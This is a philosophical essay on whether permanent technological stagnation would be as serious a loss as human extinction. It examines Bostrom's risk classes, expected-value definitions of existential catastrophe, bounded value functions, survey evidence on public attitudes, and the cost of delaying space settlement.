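# Are lost benefits as serious as extinction? The symmetry claim in existential risk prioritisation

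## What is being compared when lost benefits are set beside extinction?

Writers on the long-term future worry most that humanity may die out too soon. Some also worry that humanity may survive but never build the technology on which a very good future would depend. A few hold the symmetry claim, which is that this failure would be about as serious as extinction. The dispute over this claim is mainly ethical, but it also depends on guesses about how technology develops and how civilisations stagnate.

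Here, "lost benefits" means the value that people forgo when a beneficial technology comes late or never comes. Suppose that in one future, a war or an engineered disease kills everybody before 2100. In another, people live on Earth for several hundred thousand more years, about as healthy and rich as they are now, until an asteroid wipes them out. Research gets harder and eventually stops being worthwhile, and nobody settles another planet, halts ageing or builds a mind much better than a human one. Billions of people die early in the first future, while people alive at any given time in the second might not notice that anything had gone wrong. In both, humanity misses out on having vastly more people, or vastly better lives, than Earth can support with present technology.

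### Bostrom's classes of existential risk

Most of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted such outcomes into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. A bang is sudden extinction. In a crunch, human life continues but humanity never becomes what he called posthuman, a society of beings with much greater abilities and much longer lives. His possible causes of a crunch include exhausted resources, a world government stable enough to stop progress for good, and technological arrest, where the next steps prove too difficult. He thought a crunch much less probable than a bang, and advised against giving it a dominant role unless development slowed substantially.

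In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) replaced the posthuman standard with technological maturity, meaning capabilities that give economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. A mature civilisation could presumably settle space with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology and run minds on computers. Bostrom defines an existential catastrophe as the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential for desirable development, and an existential risk as a risk of such a catastrophe. In this literature, "humanity" usually means Earth-originating intelligent life, so descendants who were no longer *Homo sapiens* would still count.

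Bostrom's revised scheme has four classes. Human extinction means extinction before technological maturity. Permanent stagnation means that humanity survives but never reaches maturity, because civilisation collapses and never recovers, collapses and recovers repeatedly, or stops progressing. In a flawed realisation, humanity reaches maturity but irreversibly wastes most of what it could have achieved. One of his examples is a rich world run by machines without conscious experience, where there is arguably nobody to enjoy the wealth. In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity and starts well, but things later go permanently wrong. Bostrom thinks people today can do little about this except make sure that humanity reaches maturity in good condition.

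The symmetry claim concerns permanent stagnation, especially the plateau, since a collapse is plainly a disaster for those who live through it. Some classifications have no obvious place for the plateau. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) divides existential catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia, and describes the dystopia as a civilisation locked into a terrible form with little or no value. A world of ordinary, fairly contented lives that never advances looks like a dystopia only to someone who compares it with what might have been.

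Bostrom infers comparable seriousness directly from his classification of risks. He grades risks by scope (how many people and generations they affect) and severity. His worst grade of severity, "crushing", covers both death and a permanent, drastic reduction in quality of life. He argues that extinction and the other three classes of existential risk would all be crushing for nearly all future generations, so they are comparably serious and could involve similar losses of expected value. Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of 50, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 5.

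On a plateau slightly above today's level, nobody's quality of life falls. The plateau is a loss only compared with the lives people would have had with mature technology, so the argument already uses that richer future as its baseline. Cremer and Kemp criticise this assumption in *Democratising Risk*. They argue that the founding approach to the study of existential risk relies on total utilitarianism (the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of welfare), transhumanism (people should use technology to go beyond present human limits) and a strong form of longtermism (effects on the far future should dominate present choices). They consider this combination too unrepresentative of what people believe to be the field's foundation. Someone who shares their doubts can still regard extinction as a catastrophe without treating the plateau as comparable.

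Bostrom defines extinction and stagnation by purely descriptive criteria, and says that an existential catastrophe need not be bad all things considered. Calling the plateau an existential catastrophe therefore does not settle how bad it would be.

### Loss, duty and priority

Much of the disagreement over the symmetry claim comes from confusing different meanings of "comparable seriousness". It can mean that permanent stagnation would forfeit about as much value as extinction, which is a claim about size. It can also be a claim about duty, that people have about as strong an obligation to create beneficial technology as to prevent a catastrophe. Or it can be a claim about priority, that the next hour of work or the next million pounds would do about as much good on either problem. Bostrom's argument supports the claim about size. He adds that both the badness of an existential catastrophe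 and the priority of preventing one may vary considerably between moral theories.

Suppose the claim about size is true, and extinction and stagnation would each destroy 100 units of value. A laboratory that knowingly releases an organism that kills everyone would then cause the same loss as a parliament that votes down a research budget and happens to close off the only route to technological maturity. Most people would still judge that the laboratory had done something far worse, and would accept the use of force to stop the laboratory but never to stop the parliament. They might be mistaken, but the equality of the losses doesn't show that they are. Inferring equal duties from equal losses requires a further premise, that the strength of a duty depends only on the value at stake.

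Priority depends on how probable each danger is and how far a given sum of money can reduce it, as well as on the size of the loss. Suppose that extinction this century has a probability of 10% and permanent stagnation a probability of 0.1%, and that the same sum could cut either probability by a hundredth. Spending it against extinction lowers the risk from 10% to 9.9% and saves 0.1 units in expectation. Spending it against stagnation lowers the risk from 0.1% to 0.099% and saves 0.001 units, a hundred times less. These figures are invented, though Bostrom also judged in 2002 that crunches are much less likely than bangs. If stagnation were the more probable danger, or if almost nobody had yet tried the cheap ways of avoiding it, work against it could take priority even if the loss were a good deal smaller than extinction.

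A case from Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, shows that a loss can be of existential size without being a priority to prevent at all. Somebody helps a stranger across the road. The small delay changes who meets whom and so who is born, and a century later one of the people who would otherwise not have existed sets up a permanent world dictatorship. Helping the stranger led to a loss of existential size, but it would have been absurd to spend anything on preventing it, because nobody could have foreseen the connection and refusing to help was just as likely to end in the same way.

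### Never, late, and for whom

Lost benefits come in two kinds that differ enormously in scale. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) separates the benefits lost for each year that humanity delays settling space from the risk that it never settles space at all. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Astronomical waste*, people regularly use the phrase for the loss from failed expansion, although it properly refers to the loss from delay. One of the entry's examples is a writer who spoke of the astronomical waste that would follow if an asteroid killed everyone.

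The distinction between delayed and permanently lost benefits matters because only a permanent loss could plausibly be comparable to extinction. If a cure for cancer arrives in 2090 instead of 2050, the delay harms people who fall ill in those forty years, but patients in 2200 are no worse off. If the cure never arrives, every later generation is worse off. A thirty-year moratorium on a line of research appears to be a delay, so anyone who compares it to extinction has to explain why the loss would be permanent.

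How much the difference between late and never matters also depends on whose welfare counts. An impersonal view counts the welfare of all possible future people, including those who may never exist, and on such a view both of the opening scenarios forfeit nearly everything. A person-affecting view counts only effects on particular people, here mostly those already alive. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that, on such a view, if nobody then alive had a real chance of sharing in the settlement of space, sudden extinction would take about forty years of life from each of some six billion people. That would be a huge disaster, but by his estimate one of roughly the same order as world poverty or disease. The plateau would take none of those years from anyone. Present people would instead lose the chance, large or small, that advanced technology would arrive in time to extend or transform their lives.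 For them, a technology that arrives after their deaths is no better than one that never arrives. Bostrom noted in 2002 that if a desirable future is one that includes as many as possible of the people already alive, then even a smooth transition to a posthuman world eighty years later could count as an existential catastrophe. He left open whether to define a desirable future that way.

### What could be expected beforehand

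Another problem is what to measure the loss from. If losing potential means falling short of the best future that could ever have happened, then almost any history is a catastrophe. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) illustrate the difficulty with a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of ever escaping. It seems right to call this an existential catastrophe, because people have the same reasons to avoid it as to avoid the other cases. But if humanity eventually escapes and recovers, it never permanently lost its potential, and the label looks odd.

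They answer that potential is a matter of degree, and define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. The dictatorship qualifies when it takes power, because most of the expected value is lost then. If the slight chance of escape later disappears, most of the remaining expected value is lost too, and that is a second existential catastrophe.

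Greaves reaches much the same place. Read strictly, she points out, humanity's potential is the value of the best future still possible, and hardly anything ever makes a future literally impossible. A dictatorship with a 1% chance of collapse leaves the best case exactly where it was. So potential is useful only once probabilities enter into it, and at that point it amounts to expected value. On the definition she prefers, an existential catastrophe is whatever event permanently removes a large share of humanity's expected value, with immediate and painless extinction as the baseline. Leaving permanence aside, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

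E(V) − E(V if C) > α × [E(V) − E(V if X)]

where V is the value of the future, X is immediate painless extinction, and α is some large fraction; Greaves suggests that 90% and 50% would both be reasonable. The "if" takes some care. Suppose a dictatorship has made itself unshakeable but only its inner circle knows. When the public finds out, every estimate of the future collapses, and yet the discovery did no damage, because the damage was already there. Greaves therefore wants the probabilities that would result from what C causes, and not those that an observer would adopt on hearing the news that C had happened.

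If an existential catastrophe is a large fall in expected value, its opposite is a large rise. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such a rise an "existential eucatastrophe", using Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale, and they call the chance of one "existential hope". Escape from the dictatorship would be an example. The origin of life on Earth was probably another, because it may have greatly raised the expected value of the planet's future. Greaves's candidates for future eucatastrophes include the successful settlement of space, human enhancement and "friendly" advanced artificial intelligence.

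Cotton-Barratt and Ord note that under Bostrom's definition, the comparison is always with the most optimistic potential within reach, so failing to achieve a eucatastrophe counts as a catastrophe. They find it more natural to think about events than about non-events. If life could have arisen on a planet but did not, they would rather say that a eucatastrophe failed to happen than that a catastrophe went on for billions of years.

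Suppose, for example, that extinction is worth 0, a future without some beneficial technology is worth 10, and the technology would add 100. The table gives the expected value of the future for different chances that the technology will come, and shows how that value changes if somebody blocks the technology permanently or makes it certain.

| Chance that the technology comes | Expected value now | Loss if somebody blocks it | Gain if somebody makes it certain |
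|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 90 (90% of the total) | 10 (10% of the total) |
| 50% | 60 | 50 (83%) | 50 (83%) |
| 1% | 11 | 1 (9%) | 99 (nine times the total) |

If the technology was 90% likely, blocking it loses 90 units of expected value, while extinction would lose 100. Blocking it is therefore a catastrophe, if half counts as a large fraction, and nearly as great a loss as extinction. If the technology had only a 1% chance, blocking it loses 1 unit, while extinction would lose 11. That is not a catastrophe, although making the technology certain would have been an enormous eucatastrophe. The benefit forgone and the future humanity ends up with are the same in both cases. Whether a missed benefit counts as a loss, and how large a loss, depends on what people could reasonably have expected beforehand.

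The fallback matters as much as the chance. Write F for the value of a future without the technology, T for what the technology would add, and p for the probability that it comes. Extinction loses F + pT and a permanent block loses pT, so the block is as bad as extinction to the degree that

pT / (F + pT)

approaches 1. A high p will bring it there, and so will a low F. If life without the technology were worth no more than extinction, F would be 0 and the ratio would be exactly 1 whatever the odds: even with a 1% chance, the block would wipe out all the expected value there was. A defender of the symmetry claim can thus argue that mature technology was likely to come, or that a future without it would be worth very little by comparison. Those are quite different arguments, and evidence for one of them is no evidence for the other.

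The middle row of the table is the case Greaves uses to assess the notion of a eucatastrophe. She supposes that some development would make the future far better, that the future would still be far better than extinction without it, and that its probability is not close to 0 or 1. It would then be a eucatastrophe if the development happened and a catastrophe if it didn't, so making it more likely both reduces existential risk and raises existential hope. The new term adds little in such cases. When the probability is close to 0 or 1, as in the outer rows, only one of the two descriptions applies.

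Lost benefits can also differ from extinction in whether they count as events. The founding of the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet is an event, and might be a eucatastrophe. That humanity never founds one is a fact about the whole of history, and Greaves thinks it natural, though not compulsory, not to call it an event, and therefore not a catastrophe. A decision that made settlement much less likely would be an event, and could be a catastrophe. In this usage, a permanent worldwide ban on a technology may be an existential catastrophe, while a slow loss of interest in it, with the same result, may involve no catastrophe that anyone could date.

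Greaves is also unpersuaded by one practical use that Cotton-Barratt and Ord make of existential hope. They say that people who try to leave the world robustly prepared for whatever comes are working to increase it. She finds the connection obscure because, to the extent that what comes is further danger, preparing for it simply reduces existential risk. She allows that raising the chance of a eucatastrophe may be extraordinarily valuable, but only if some plausible candidate exists and people can do something effective to make it more likely without sacrificing too much. She thinks it is somewhat open whether these conditions hold, and does not try to settle the question.

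## Is permanent stagnation nearly as bad as extinction?

When Bostrom calls stagnation "of comparable seriousness" to extinction, he leaves open how close the two losses are. His estimates of the size of the future settle that, if one grants his assumptions about value. He supposes that a life usually has significant positive value, that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and that it makes no difference when a life occurs or whether the person already exists. The argument then goes like this:

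1. The value of the future is the sum of the value of the lives in it, without any upper limit.
2. Nearly all of the value that the future could contain depends on mature technology.
3. A civilisation in permanent stagnation never gets that technology.
4. So permanent stagnation forfeits nearly everything that extinction would forfeit.

The third premise is true by definition, but it leaves open whether any real stagnation would be permanent. Applying the argument to a particular technology requires a further premise, that humanity cannot reach maturity without that technology. Some longtermists make this claim about advanced AI.

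### The arithmetic

Bostrom supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and that a billion people can live on it sustainably. He gives the total as 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each, which is 10¹⁸ years of human life. For the part of the universe that humanity's descendants could reach, his lower bound is 10³⁴ years of biological human life. On these figures, a civilisation that stayed on Earth until the planet became uninhabitable would realise one part in 10¹⁶ of what was possible. It would lose 99.99999999999999% of the potential that extinction would lose entirely.

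This ratio is set by the number of habitable planets. Bostrom assumes that one star in a thousand has a planet on which a billion people could live for a billion years, as they could on Earth, so his 10³⁴ life-years amount to about 10¹⁶ Earths. He admits that these assumptions are debatable, but even if he has overestimated the number of planets by a factor of a million, a plateau on Earth would still yield only one ten-billionth of the possible life-years.

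He also gives a lower bound of 10⁵⁴ life-years for a future in which most minds run on computers. And a plateau might end much sooner than the Earth does. A population of ten billion that lasts another 100,000 years, until an asteroid or a supervolcano kills everyone, would have 10¹⁵ life-years in total.

| What humanity could have had | Life-years | Share that a billion-year plateau keeps | Share that a 100,000-year plateau keeps |
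|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth alone | 10¹⁸ | All of it | 0.1% |
| Biological humans across the reachable universe | 10³⁴ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Minds running on computers | 10⁵⁴ | 10⁻³⁶ | 10⁻³⁹ |

Bostrom uses the Earth-only estimate in the first row to show that the case against extinction doesn't depend on space travel. Even with 10¹⁶ lives at stake, lowering the risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. On the same estimate, though, a billion-year plateau would mean worse lives than people could have had, but not fewer of them. The shorter plateau does lose 99.9% of the total, but only because it ends in early extinction. So extinction is an enormous loss on all three estimates, while a long plateau is a comparable loss only if humanity could have spread into space, moved into computers or made life on Earth very much better.

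"Nearly as bad" is also a claim about proportions, and the absolute difference is still large. On the same figures, a billion-year plateau would have 10¹⁶ more lives than extinction, which is more than a million times the number of people now alive. Someone who could choose only between these two outcomes would have an overwhelming reason to choose the plateau.

### More lives or better ones

Bostrom argues that so much value depends on mature technology because it would let people reach far more matter and energy and get more value out of each unit. In the table, the step from 10¹⁸ to 10³⁴ comes from reaching more planets, and most of the step from there to 10⁵⁴ comes from supporting more life with the same resources.

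Reaching maturity would not be enough, however. Bostrom counts a civilisation as mature if it could quickly develop and use the relevant technologies, whether or not it chooses to. A civilisation that could settle the galaxy but prefers to stay at home is therefore mature, although it may contain no more lives than the plateau does. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) calculate in *No Easy Eutopia* that, if value is proportional to resources, even an ideal society throughout the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of the feasible value, since humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies. Anyone who calls the plateau a near-total loss on these grounds has to say the same of a happy civilisation that fills only one galaxy.

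Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so that a low value for any one of them greatly reduces the total. In their toy model, each factor takes a random value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, and even a future in the top 0.1% is worth only about 0.48. If this is roughly right, the future lost to stagnation would probably have been mediocre rather than the best imaginable. This hardly matters on the additive view, because 3% of 10³⁴ is still far more than 10¹⁸. It would matter much more to someone who thought a plateau could have, say, a tenth of the value of the best future.

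Some people care little about the number of future lives but would still regret it if lives never got much better. For them, how bad stagnation would be depends on how good a life can be. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term future, offers a test. Suppose you could choose between a gamble and a guaranteed ten years as good throughout as the best experiences of your life. The gamble gives you a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience possible for any being, and otherwise ten years that are neither good nor bad. If you prefer the guarantee, you presumably don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best you have had.

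Some evidence points the other way. In one preliminary survey that Forethought cites, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, and many gave much higher ratios. Humans also faced no evolutionary pressure to become as happy as a mind can be. A person can die in minutes, and nothing else that brief can help their reproduction as much as death harms it, which may be why terrible pain is so much easier to cause than rapture. Forethought leaves the question open.

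Quality of life alone could therefore support the symmetry claim, but only if mature technology made lives many times better. For the same number of people, the loss from stagnation would be 90% of the loss from extinction if mature technology made lives on Earth ten times as good as lives on the plateau, and 50% if it made them twice as good.

### Is advanced AI necessary?

People who think that missing out on advanced AI would be a loss on the scale of extinction usually point to how hard the remaining problems are. Settling other star systems, stopping ageing and protecting the planet from every natural hazard may all be beyond unaided human researchers. The difficulty of these problems is a good reason to expect AI to help, but it doesn't show that AI is necessary. AI is necessary only if people without it would go on failing for as long as the Earth could support them. If researchers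 without AI would take ten thousand years to do what AI could help them do in fifty, its absence causes a delay. Bostrom regards a delay of even several million years as brief, given how long the future could be.

The definition of technological maturity may make it look easier than it is to show that AI is necessary. Bostrom lists building superintelligent minds among the things a mature civilisation could do, so by definition nobody can reach maturity without being able to build advanced AI. But it doesn't follow that people need AI to settle space, or that a civilisation able but unwilling to build such minds has stagnated.

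Write q for the chance that humanity reaches a vast, good future with the technology, and r for the chance that it gets there without it. If every lesser future is negligible by comparison, as the additive view implies, then giving up the technology forfeits this share of the expected value:

1 − r/q

Let q be 50%. If r is 25%, giving up AI loses half of the expected value. If r is 5%, it loses 90%, which is comparable to extinction. But someone who claims that a future without AI would realise only a billionth of what was possible would need to be sure, to about one part in a billion, that nobody will ever find another way. It's hard to see what could justify such confidence about the next million years of research, let alone the next billion. The more a vast future is worth, the weaker this claim becomes, because a slim chance of reaching that future by another route is also worth more.

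The comparison has so far given extinction a value of zero, but Bostrom notes that another intelligent species might evolve in the time Earth has left. He thinks this is far from certain, and adds that such a species might lack the qualities that people have reason to value. Suppose the chance that it would fill the reachable universe with lives as good as ours is one in 10¹⁵. On the additive view, that chance is worth 10¹⁹ life-years, ten times as much as a billion-year plateau. A guaranteed plateau in which humans permanently blocked any successor would then be worse than extinction. Some people may accept this conclusion, but others will see it as a reason to doubt that value adds up in the way the first premise requires.

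Extinction through AI raises a similar problem. The forum post *why i reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* objects that Bostrom's original argument concerned the loss of all intelligent life on Earth, such as a massive asteroid might cause. AI systems that killed every human might go on to build a civilisation of their own, so we can't assume that the future would have no value once humans were gone. An impersonal view would have to count the AI systems' lives if they were conscious and lived well, but if they had no experiences at all, the result would be as empty as the aftermath of the asteroid.

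### A ceiling on value

Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to define what it means for one future to have half, or a billionth, of the value of another. A very good future is more than twice as good as a modest one if a 50–50 gamble between the very good future and imminent extinction is better than a guarantee of the modest one. On Bostrom's figures, someone who adds up life-years without limit should give up a guaranteed billion-year plateau for a one in 10¹⁵ chance of filling the reachable universe, with extinction otherwise. Most people would think this mad, including some who at first found each premise plausible.

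One way out is to hold that value has a ceiling. Forethought formulates a bounded version of total utilitarianism as follows:

V(o) = f(v₁(o) + v₂(o) + … + vₙ(o))

Here o is a possible outcome and vᵢ(o) is the wellbeing of individual i in that outcome, or zero if that individual never exists. The function f always increases with total wellbeing but never exceeds an upper limit. Extra happy lives always make the world better, though by less and less.

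The intuition behind the ceiling comes from a case that Forethought calls common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and artificial minds suffer very little. According to Forethought, on a common-sense view, no future could be good enough to justify giving this one up for a 0.1% chance of reaching it and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction.

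Common-sense utopia isn't strictly stagnation, because science and technology continue to advance in it. But if progress stopped once people had reached this condition, far below the feasible maximum, humanity would have stagnated permanently in Bostrom's sense. I doubt many readers would think that most of the value had disappeared.

But this intuition is weaker evidence than it looks. Someone who prefers common-sense utopia to a 0.1% chance of the best future need only think that utopia has more than a thousandth of the best future's value. They could still think that stopping at common-sense utopia would lose 99% of what was possible. To reject the symmetry claim, they would have to turn down much better odds, such as an even chance.

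A worked example shows what the ceiling would have to be like. Let f be the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, one of the functions that Forethought mentions. It rises from 0 in nearly a straight line, then bends and flattens out just below 1. Let x be the number of good life-years that humanity has still to live, and k a scale that fixes how soon the curve bends:

V = tanh(x / k)

Extinction now gives x = 0 and V = 0. Filling the reachable universe gives a V of almost exactly 1 for any k in the table below. If k is 10¹⁸ life-years, a good billion-year plateau on Earth has a V of tanh(1), or about 0.76. Stagnation then loses 24% as much value as extinction, so the symmetry claim fails. Somebody with these values should swap the plateau for a gamble between the vast future and extinction only if the chance of the vast future is above 76%.

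| Scale k, in life-years | Loss from a billion-year plateau | Loss from a 100,000-year plateau | Loss from extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | Almost none | 24% | 100% |
| 10¹⁸ | 24% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 10²¹ | 99.9% | 99.9999% | 100% |

A ceiling on value isn't enough by itself to defeat the symmetry claim. If k is a thousand times larger, value is still bounded, but the billion-year plateau loses 99.9% of it. To defeat the claim for a shorter plateau, the ceiling would have to be lower still. The symmetry fails only if the curve bends near the amount of good life the stagnant civilisation will have, and choosing k for that reason assumes the answer.

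Forethought, like Moorhouse and MacAskill, raises bounded value largely to argue against it. One problem is that a bound makes the value of what people do now depend on lives unconnected to theirs, such as those of ancient societies or distant aliens. Suppose the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which contains vast numbers of aliens. Then either the aliens have already brought total value close to the ceiling, and human extinction hardly matters, or the ceiling is so high that f is practically a straight line over the range humanity can affect. In the second case, value is again practically additive, so the symmetry holds.

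One could instead put the ceiling on the difference that humanity makes, so that value created by aliens doesn't count towards it. But Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that such views conflict with stochastic dominance, the principle that an option is better if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. Bad things raise another problem. Suppose good and bad things each have their own ceiling, and common-sense utopia gets at least halfway to the ceiling on good. By the same scale, one star system full of misery gets at least halfway to the ceiling on bad, and so cancels at least half of the good in a civilisation that otherwise fills the reachable universe with happiness. Common-sense utopia could then be the better future, in which case stopping there would be no loss.

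Adding good and bad together before applying the ceiling avoids this result but has another odd implication. If a million galaxies of good exactly offset a million galaxies of bad, adding one utopia around a single star can lift the whole from worthless to excellent. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that views on which a near-best future is easy to reach are a narrow and rather implausible group.

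Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider someone who is unsure whether value has a ceiling. In an illustration with made-up figures, extinction has a value of 0 and the best feasible future has a value of 1. Common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on an unbounded view and 0.8 on each of two bounded views. If the person gives the three views equal credence, utopia's average value is about 0.53, so stopping there would lose a little under half of what extinction would. But this average assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same size on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill find other ways of comparing the views more plausible, and those give the unbounded view more influence. The average therefore doesn't give someone who is unsure sufficient reason to reject the symmetry claim.

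### The charge of techno-utopianism

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp object that Bostrom's definition of existential risk puts near-term extinction in a nuclear war in the same category as a billion years of sustainable, equitable life without major technological progress. They suspect most people would find it unintuitive to treat these as morally equivalent. They don't think a more abstract definition solves the problem. If an existential catastrophe is a loss of humanity's potential, somebody has to decide what that potential is for, and people who value virtue, freedom or equality may see nothing abhorrent in a long future without industry.

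Cremer and Kemp cite survey figures to support the charge of unrepresentativeness. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of views to which total utilitarianism belongs. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men. These figures are weak evidence of what people in general believe. Cremer and Kemp also accept that an unpopular view may be correct. They propose separating research on how humanity might die out from debate about which kinds of society would be good.

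Bostrom's 2013 paper predates this criticism but can be used to answer it. Cremer and Kemp say his scheme counts anything short of fully exploiting the available matter as failure, but he requires only the capability to do so, as the example of the stay-at-home civilisation shows. He also argues that because people today may be badly confused about what a good future would contain, they should try to leave their descendants with more knowledge, better judgement, more ability to cooperate and more technology, and with values that the process has not corrupted. On this argument, maturity is worth having because it keeps options open, including the option of living simply. A permanent plateau would close most of those options to people who might have had good reasons to want them.

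This argument is a fair answer to the complaint that Bostrom has written his own tastes into a definition, but it gives less support to the symmetry claim. Extinction closes every option, while people on a plateau can still argue about what matters, correct injustices and change how they live. They lose the options that need more technology, and how bad that loss is depends on the question about value that the argument was supposed to leave open.

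Bostrom's other moral grounds for avoiding existential catastrophe also fit extinction much better than the plateau. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees the future of humanity as a shared project that includes the pursuit of knowledge, a more just and peaceful society, the arts, and the lives of people's children and grandchildren. Extinction ends that whole project, while a plateau ends or slows only part of the pursuit of knowledge. Bostrom also suggests that people may have a duty to hand on what they inherited from their ancestors, which people on a plateau can still do. He argues that if a small genocide is wrong and a large one no less wrong, killing everybody must be wrong too, but that argument doesn't apply to a society that merely stops inventing things. Cremer and Kemp seem right at least that many moral outlooks condemn extinction, while the claim that stagnation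 is nearly as bad draws most of its support from the additive one.

### How people judge the loss of a very good future

Cremer and Kemp want more evidence about what the public thinks. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested a thought experiment by Derek Parfit that compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everybody. Parfit thought that most people would see the greater difference between the first two outcomes, but he saw it between the last two, because only the last destroys the whole future. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. The researchers chose 80% to make recovery more believable. They then asked those who had ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, whether the difference was greater between the first two or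 the last two.

Different groups read different versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In the third, participants were reminded to consider the long-term consequences. In the fourth, if humanity survived, it lived for a very long time in a future "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime or depression. The table gives the share who thought that the step from 80% to 100% was greater.

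| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People whose main cause is existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further information | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The most useful comparison is between the last two rows. Both versions draw attention to the long term, but only the second states that it will be wonderful, and adding that statement raised the share by 27 or 28 percentage points in both public samples. So people seem to count the loss of a good future as part of what makes extinction bad, as defenders of the symmetry claim need them to. The last column comes from only 71 people, and the difference within it was not statistically significant. The students' figures also leave out about a third of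 those who read the plain version, because those students didn't give the expected ranking.

None of this shows that people regard stagnation as comparable to extinction. The middle outcome was a massacre, followed by a full recovery in the version with the very good future. That future was long, peaceful and happy, much closer to common-sense utopia than to 10³⁴ life-years in space. In a separate US survey, Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, which is weak support for a premise the whole calculation depends on. A direct test would present a very good future, a comfortable plateau and extinction, and ask whether the first step down or the second was greater. On Bostrom's figures, the first is about 10¹⁶ times as large as the second.

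More recent surveys suggest that few people reason in this way even about extinction. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that between 66% and 70% of participants in two US samples and one Chinese sample thought that extinction within the next hundred years would be bad. Between 21% and 27% thought it neither good nor bad. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress and the failure to protect future generations. A plateau would preserve existing progress and need not leave later generations unprotected. When US participants ranked eight social issues, reducing the risk of extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Coleman and colleagues then gave another group 10 to 15 minutes of training in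 expected value, with examples in which an unlikely disaster deserves priority because so much is at stake. The training did not affect how highly they ranked preventing extinction.

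## Does it matter that a missed technology can still be developed later?

The comparison between stagnation and extinction assumes that a missed technology is never developed, but it is usually developed later. How much this weakens the symmetry claim depends on how much harm a delay does and how easily it can turn into a permanent loss.

### The cost of a late start

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom calculated how much would be lost, for total utilitarians, by delaying space settlement. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars and that each could support 10¹⁰ biological humans, or 10²³ people in total at any one time. A century-long life lasts about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so each second of delay in settling the supercluster loses about 3 × 10¹³ potential lives, which Bostrom gives as more than ten trillion. The loss would be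 far larger if minds ran on computers. By the estimates he used, one star could power 10⁴² operations a second and a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ at most, so each star could run 10²⁵ minds. Across the supercluster, that is a loss of about 3 × 10²⁸ lives a second, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹.

These numbers might persuade a total utilitarian that speed matters more than anything else. Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion, because humanity might never settle space at all, and the same vast population depends on that. Let v be the value that the settled supercluster would produce each year, and T the number of years for which it could go on. A delay of D years loses vD, while cutting the risk of failure by one percentage point gains 0.01vT. The loss and the gain are equal when

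D = 0.01T

Galaxies last for billions of years. If T is only one billion years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years, and Bostrom puts the figure at over ten million. With the same T, a thirty-year moratorium does as much damage as raising the risk of extinction by three millionths of a percentage point.

Since v cancels out, the enormous numbers of lives do not affect the result. Someone who thinks each star could support only ten thousand people should still accept ten million years of delay. The result depends on how long the good period lasts and on counting its last years as much as its first.

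| How long the good period lasts | Delay worth accepting to cut the risk by one percentage point |
|---|---|
| 1 billion years | 10 million years |
| 1 million years | 10,000 years |
| 1,000 years | 10 years |
| For ever, but with value discounted by 1% a year | 1 year |

The last row shows how much the answer depends on not discounting. At a discount rate of 1% a year, an endless future is worth only as much as a hundred undiscounted years, so even a short delay loses a significant share of its value. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, rejects such discounting. He cites evidence that people are roughly indifferent to when a benefit arrives if it goes to others, such as their children or a future generation, and he thinks there are strong moral reasons to treat people equally whenever they live.

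A continuing risk of extinction has much the same effect as a discount rate. If every future century carried a one-in-six chance of extinction, humanity could expect to last only about another 550 years, and reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth five or six years of delay. Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends on the future becoming fairly safe once humanity is past the present dangers.

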